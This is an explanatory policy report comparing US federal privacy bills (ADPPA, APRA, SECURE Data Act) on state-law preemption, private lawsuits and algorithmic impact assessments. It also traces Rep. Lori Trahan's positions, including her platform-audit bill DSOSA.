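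Pallone and Eshoo were partly arguing about different things, because Pallone compared the ADPPA with the state laws of 2022, while Eshoo worried about laws that states might need later. Congress's record since then supports her doubts about how quickly it acts. It also supports a warning from Jerry McNerney, another California Democrat, who told the committee that if the bill failed, there might not be another chance "for a good long time". More than four years later, people in states without a privacy law still lack the protections that the ADPPA would have given them.

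Much of section 403, which covered private suits, was meant to stop lawyers from sending companies threatening letters in bulk to collect settlements. It restricted the letters and required the FTC to study their economic effects every five years, including effects on insurance rates and new companies. Because there were no fixed damages, lawyers also could not claim a set sum for each of a million users.

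The same limits would have weakened honest claims. Few people would spend years in court over a loss they might value at $50. A group suit can make such a case worth bringing, but the ADPPA would have let companies use their terms of service to stop adults from joining one. The public seemed to support a right to sue, at least in principle. In a 2022 poll cited in the committee's report, 82 percent of respondents supported letting individuals sue over privacy violations.

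### The SECURE Data Act drops the trade

The Republicans' 2026 bill, the SECURE Data Act, returned to the position of their 2021 draft. It would override state laws that "relate to" its provisions, and it would not let people sue. Courts usually read "relate to" more broadly than the ADPPA's phrase, "covered by", so the new bill would probably override more state law than the ADPPA, depending on its exceptions. California's Delete Act is an obvious candidate to be overridden, because the federal bill has its own rules for data brokers.

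Trahan criticized the bill at the June hearing, but she did not use her time to discuss preemption or private suits.

### What would happen to a Massachusetts privacy law?

Massachusetts has a comprehensive privacy bill pending, but the differences between the federal approaches are easier to see with a simpler, hypothetical law. Suppose the state banned companies from selling residents' precise location, even with consent, and let residents sue for $1,000 per sale. The ban would be stricter than the ADPPA, which would have allowed such sales if the person expressly agreed.

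| Federal approach | State ban on sales | State right to $1,000 | Federal suit over a sale without consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADPPA | Probably overridden | Probably overridden | Yes, after about two and a half years, for actual losses |
| ADPPA with Eshoo's amendment | Survives | Survives | Same as the ADPPA |
| APRA, May 2024 draft | Probably overridden | Probably overridden | Yes, once the law takes effect, for actual losses |
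| SECURE Data Act | Probably overridden | Probably overridden | No |

The ADPPA entries are marked "probably" because Massachusetts could argue that its law created "a remedy for civil relief" and so remained in force under section 404(c). If that argument failed, a weather app could sell the location of any resident who had agreed to the sale. The state's attorney general could still enforce the federal rules in court, and Massachusetts could keep its separate data breach notification law.

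Under Eshoo's amendment, the weather app would have to stop selling Massachusetts residents' location data, even if they had agreed to the sale. It would have to identify which users lived in the state or apply a single policy nationwide. Businesses object to this burden, while supporters of a federal floor see it as a way for one state's protection to spread to others.

### Evidence from other bills

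Trahan has defended state law in debates on other subjects. In May 2025, Trahan (2025) urged House colleagues to vote against a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. She called it a "giveaway" to the big technology companies that she said had blocked every update to privacy law, and said voters did not want Congress to give those companies "blanket immunity". Her opposition is consistent with her vote for the ADPPA, which offered a detailed federal law in exchange for overriding state laws, because the budget bill would have suspended state laws without adding federal protections.

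She has also tried to protect a Massachusetts right-to-repair measure that voters backed in 2020. Such laws help owners and independent shops get what they need to fix a product. When the committee considered H.R. 7389, a bill with right-to-repair provisions, she raised concerns about its effect on her state. Guthrie replied that the bill did not preempt any state laws. According to Legis1, Trahan and Jake Auchincloss, another Massachusetts Democrat, got Guthrie and Pallone to promise to work with the state's attorney general before a floor vote. The committee then approved the bill 48 to 1, with Auchincloss voting against it.

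Her clearest position on preemption comes from her work on AI. She and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill on AI developers. Section 9(b) limits what states may do, and her section-by-section summary of 19 November 2026 calls for floor preemption. If she wanted the same for privacy, she would be closer to Eshoo's amendment than to the ADPPA she voted for. But she has not made that connection herself, and the cost argument applies differently to the two subjects, because a privacy law covers businesses across most of the economy, including small shops, while few companies develop advanced AI and those that do can better afford to follow several states' rules.

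## What did the bills require of algorithms, and what has Trahan proposed?

The ADPPA and the first two drafts of the APRA would have banned companies from using personal data in ways that discriminate and required large companies to assess the impact of their algorithms. House committee leaders cut both provisions from the APRA in June 2024. Trahan has made no known statement on the assessments in either bill or on their removal. Her own proposal for checking companies' algorithms is the Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act of 2022. It covers only online platforms and would add checks by outside auditors and researchers to the companies' own reports.

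### Section 207 of the ADPPA

Section 207 began by banning companies from collecting, processing or transferring personal data in a way that discriminated by race, color, religion, national origin, sex or disability in access to goods or services. The text in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's report made exceptions for private clubs, companies testing themselves for discrimination, and efforts to diversify a pool of applicants or customers.

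The rest of the section dealt mostly with "covered algorithms", processes that used machine learning, AI or similarly complex techniques to make a decision involving personal data, or to help a person make one. The definition included ranking and recommending content, so it covered social media feeds as well as credit scores. It probably didn't cover an employer's own software for screening job applicants, because the bill's definition of personal data excluded what employers collect for hiring.

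A large data holder had to assess any covered algorithm that it used in a way that posed a "consequential risk of harm". The first assessment was due within two years of enactment, with another every year after that. Each had to cover:

1. how the company designed the algorithm
2. its purpose and proposed uses
3. the data it used, including any training data
4. its outputs
5. whether it was necessary and proportionate to its purpose
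6. what the company had done or would do to reduce potential harm

The last item came with a list of harms to consider, including harm to people under 17; unfair access to housing, education, jobs, health care, insurance or credit; and unequal effects by race, sex or political party registration.

Design evaluations applied to companies of any size and came earlier, before an algorithm's release. A company that knowingly developed a covered algorithm to help make a "consequential decision", a term the bill did not define, had to examine the algorithm's design and inputs to reduce the same listed harms.

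Companies had to send both documents to the FTC within 30 days of finishing them, and to Congress on request. They could choose whether to publish a summary, and could withhold trade secrets and other confidential information from the public. The FTC could use the documents to enforce the ADPPA or existing consent orders, but for little else. An assessment that revealed unequal treatment could therefore help the FTC bring a case under the discrimination ban. An unfavorable assessment did not by itself require a company to stop using the algorithm.

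### A lender under the ADPPA

Suppose a nonbank lender has $300 million in annual revenue, data on 6 million people and sensitive data on 250,000, and uses a machine learning model to approve or reject loans. It appears to qualify as a large data holder, which requires at least $250 million in revenue, data on more than 5 million people, and sensitive data on more than 200,000.

But data that a company used solely to provide or bill for a requested product did not count toward the 5 million. If the lender used 1.5 million borrowers' records only to service their loans, its count would fall to 4.5 million and it would not have to do the annual assessment. Those records would count if the lender also used them to market credit cards, and arguably if it used them to train the loan model.

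If the lender qualified, it would need to assess the model, since the list of harms covers access to credit. If the president had signed the bill on 1 January 2023, the first assessment would have been due by 1 January 2025. The lender would have to describe the model, the applicant data it uses and the past loans used to train it. It would also have to explain what it was doing about unequal effects, such as comparing rejection rates for Black and white applicants with similar incomes.

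The lender or software vendor that built the model would have to complete a design evaluation before releasing a new version, regardless of the lender's size. This example does not account for the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the existing privacy law for financial firms, which might have changed how the ADPPA applied to the lender's data.

### The APRA's version

The APRA draft of April 2024 kept most of section 207. Inside Privacy's *Certain Provisions in the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024* (2024) shows that it still used the "consequential risk of harm" test. The May House draft narrowed the requirement to algorithms that help make a "consequential decision", which it defined as one about a person's access to housing, jobs, credit, education, health care, insurance or public accommodations. Under it, the lender's model would still need an assessment, but an ordinary social media feed would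 not.

The May draft also let companies hire a "certified independent auditor" instead of assessing themselves. The auditor could not have worked on the algorithm, and could not work for, or have a financial stake in, a company that used it. Outside assessments were optional, although The Record's *With protections against AI bias removed* describes them as mandatory.

A company that assessed itself had to send the assessment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. A company that hired an auditor only had to certify to the NTIA that the work was complete and keep the report for five years, so the agency would not automatically see the auditor's findings. Congress could ask for the assessment. In the April draft, reports had gone to the FTC, according to R Street Institute's *House Energy and Commerce panel advances draft privacy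 bill*.

The APRA added a right that section 207 did not contain. Under the May draft, a company using an algorithm for a consequential decision would have to tell the people affected and let them have a human decide instead. A loan applicant, for example, could ask for a loan officer to decide. The lender could refuse if human review was technically impracticable or "prohibitively costly", but it would have to explain why. A lender whose business depends on instant approvals could easily make that argument. The right would start only after the FTC published guidance, which it had two years to do, and the draft set no fallback date if the FTC was late.

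### The June 2024 deletion

The 20 June draft removed the sections on civil rights and algorithms, and on opting out of automated decisions. Those sections had taken up 13 of the previous draft's 174 pages, by The Record's count.

Rodgers and Pallone had agreed on the new text, but their spokespeople did not answer The Record's request for comment. Joe Jones, IAPP's research director, thought the deletion was probably the result of "horse trading" and said that adding too much to a bill can delay it. According to IAPP's *American Privacy Rights Act markup canceled, next US House steps uncertain*, the changes "arguably favored" Republican positions. The deletion was most likely a concession to win Republican votes, though neither leader is known to have confirmed it.

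At the April hearing, Rodgers asked whether companies should have to conduct the assessments, according to the Tiber Creek Group's summary. Kara Frederick of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, said they should. David Brody of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law told members that companies often release algorithms without enough testing, and that some people then lose opportunities or pay higher prices.

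The deletion lost the bill support from civil rights groups, and Republican leaders still objected to other parts, so if it was meant as a concession, it failed. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Society Letter to House Energy and Commerce Committee Leadership* (2024), which the American Civil Liberties Union and others joined, said the bill should not advance unless the committee restored the provisions. Tech Policy Press' *US Congress Must Restore Fairness Protections to Privacy Bill* argued that they were needed even though other laws already ban discrimination in housing, jobs and credit, because those laws are poorly enforced and other areas, such as education, also need protection.

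Trahan is not known to have responded. In a May 2025 speech looking back on the APRA, she said the Republican Speaker and Majority Leader "caved" once big technology companies lobbied against it. She did not mention that the committee's leaders, one from each party, had already cut the algorithm provisions. She also complained that Republicans had rejected "simple transparency legislation" that would let independent auditors check whether technology companies were breaking the law, but she did not connect these audits to the assessments in either privacy bill.

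### Trahan's bill on online platforms

Trahan introduced the Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act (H.R. 6796) on 18 February 2022, four months before the ADPPA. Her office's *Fact Sheet* says social media companies have for years told the government, "Trust us, we have processes to keep users safe." The bill would have created a 500-employee bureau at the FTC to check those processes.

DSOSA would place its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 66 million monthly users in the United States, about a fifth of the population. The *DSOSA Influence Operations Fact Sheet* from Trahan's office names Facebook, YouTube and Twitter as examples. At least once a year, each platform would have to assess the serious risks its service created, such as the spread of illegal content, discrimination, and harm to children or elections. It would have to consider how its recommendation algorithms, advertising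 systems and data collection added to those risks, and report to the FTC on what it was doing about them.

According to the general fact sheet, platforms would publish their assessments. But the bill itself, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act of 2022* (2022), exempts the reports from public records requests and has the FTC publish an annual overview of the risks instead.

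So far the process resembles the ADPPA's, because the company studies itself and reports to the FTC. But Trahan's bill also required an annual independent audit. The auditor would give an opinion on whether the platform had fully described its known risks, whether its methods for finding risks were adequate, and whether it had carried out the fixes it reported. The platform would have to give the audit report to the FTC.

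The bill's research provisions could help identify risks that both a platform and its auditors had missed. The FTC would certify researchers at universities and nonprofits to study how platforms' algorithms and design affect society, and the companies would have to give them data. These provisions would cover platforms with as few as 10 million monthly users.

Suppose a platform's advertising system shows apartment listings mostly to white users. Under the ADPPA, the FTC would learn of this from the platform's assessment only if the company had looked for the problem and described it honestly. Under Trahan's bill, an auditor could catch the company leaving out a problem it knew about. Researchers could also find the pattern in a detailed library of the platform's advertisements, which the fact sheet says would help reveal discriminatory targeting.

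| | ADPPA | APRA, May 2024 draft | Trahan's 2022 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must do assessments | Large data holders | Large data holders | Platforms with 66 million U.S. users |
| What they assess | Algorithms that pose a consequential risk of harm | Algorithms used for consequential decisions | Serious risks from the whole platform |
| Outside audit | Not required | Optional | Every year |
| Who receives the results | FTC | NTIA, unless the company hires an auditor | FTC |
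| Researchers' access to company data | Not required | Not required | Required |

Trahan's bill also had an opt-out, but it applied to recommendations instead of decisions about loans or jobs. The largest platforms would have to offer a version of their feeds that did not use personal information to choose what people see, and either make it the default or display it prominently.

The bill would not have applied to the lender, so it could not replace section 207. When Trahan introduced it, she called this kind of oversight one of the "necessary complements" to antitrust and data protection reforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *Reps. Trahan, Schiff, Casten Introduce Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act*. She prefers outside audits of platforms, and her FRONTIER Act on AI developers also includes outside audits, but this does not show that she thought the ADPPA's assessments were too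 weak. The 2022 bill had five sponsors, all Democrats, and died in committee, according to LegiScan's *Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act of 2022* (2022).

### Criticisms of the assessments

Critics of the ADPPA's assessments objected that companies would assess their own algorithms. An earlier text had called for an "external, independent auditor or researcher", as the law firm DLA Piper (2022) noted. The July 2022 version dropped this requirement, which The Nexus of Privacy's *ADPPA's algorithmic impact assessments are too weak to protect civil rights* called vital. The FTC would still have received every assessment and could have used it in enforcement. Requiring outside auditors does not fully solve the problem, since a company that chooses its own auditor can look for a lenient one. The May 2024 APRA draft let companies choose their auditors and also let them withhold the auditor's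 report from the FTC.

Businesses usually object to the cost of these assessments, though there is no known estimate of it. The ADPPA required the annual assessments only from large companies, let them focus on the parts of an algorithm that might cause harm, and allowed the FTC to exempt low-risk algorithms. The design evaluations are harder to defend on cost, because even a five-person startup building a credit model would have had to do one. But the algorithm provisions were not the main cause of business opposition to the APRA. Advertisers were still warning of economic ruin after the June draft removed those provisions, according to Biometric Update's *Opposition to U.S. federal privacy law grows louder*.

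Some also worried that companies would have to answer for risks they could not control. Shaundra Watson of BSA, a software industry group, wanted the APRA to give each company the duties it was best able to carry out, according to IAPP's *How APRA could affect AI*. The May draft partly did this by requiring developers to give large data holders the information needed for their assessments. For example, the lender's software vendor would have to explain the loan model's known limitations.

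Others thought the FTC had too little power to fill in the details. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports pointed out that the April draft let the agency issue only guidance on consequential decisions, not binding rules. He told IAPP that five or ten years later, "we still might not even know what some of this means". The ADPPA had a similar gap. It let the FTC make rules on how to submit assessments and which algorithms to exempt, but not on what a good assessment looked like. A supporter of these limits could reply that Congress, not an agency, should decide companies' obligations to the public. The May draft did spell out which decisions counted as consequential.

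Trahan's bill instead left most of the details to FTC rules. That would have made the requirements easier to update, but it would also have given a federal agency a say in how platforms handle risks to "civic discourse", which is close to regulating speech. According to the fact sheet, the rules would be "content neutral" and the new bureau would employ constitutional lawyers.
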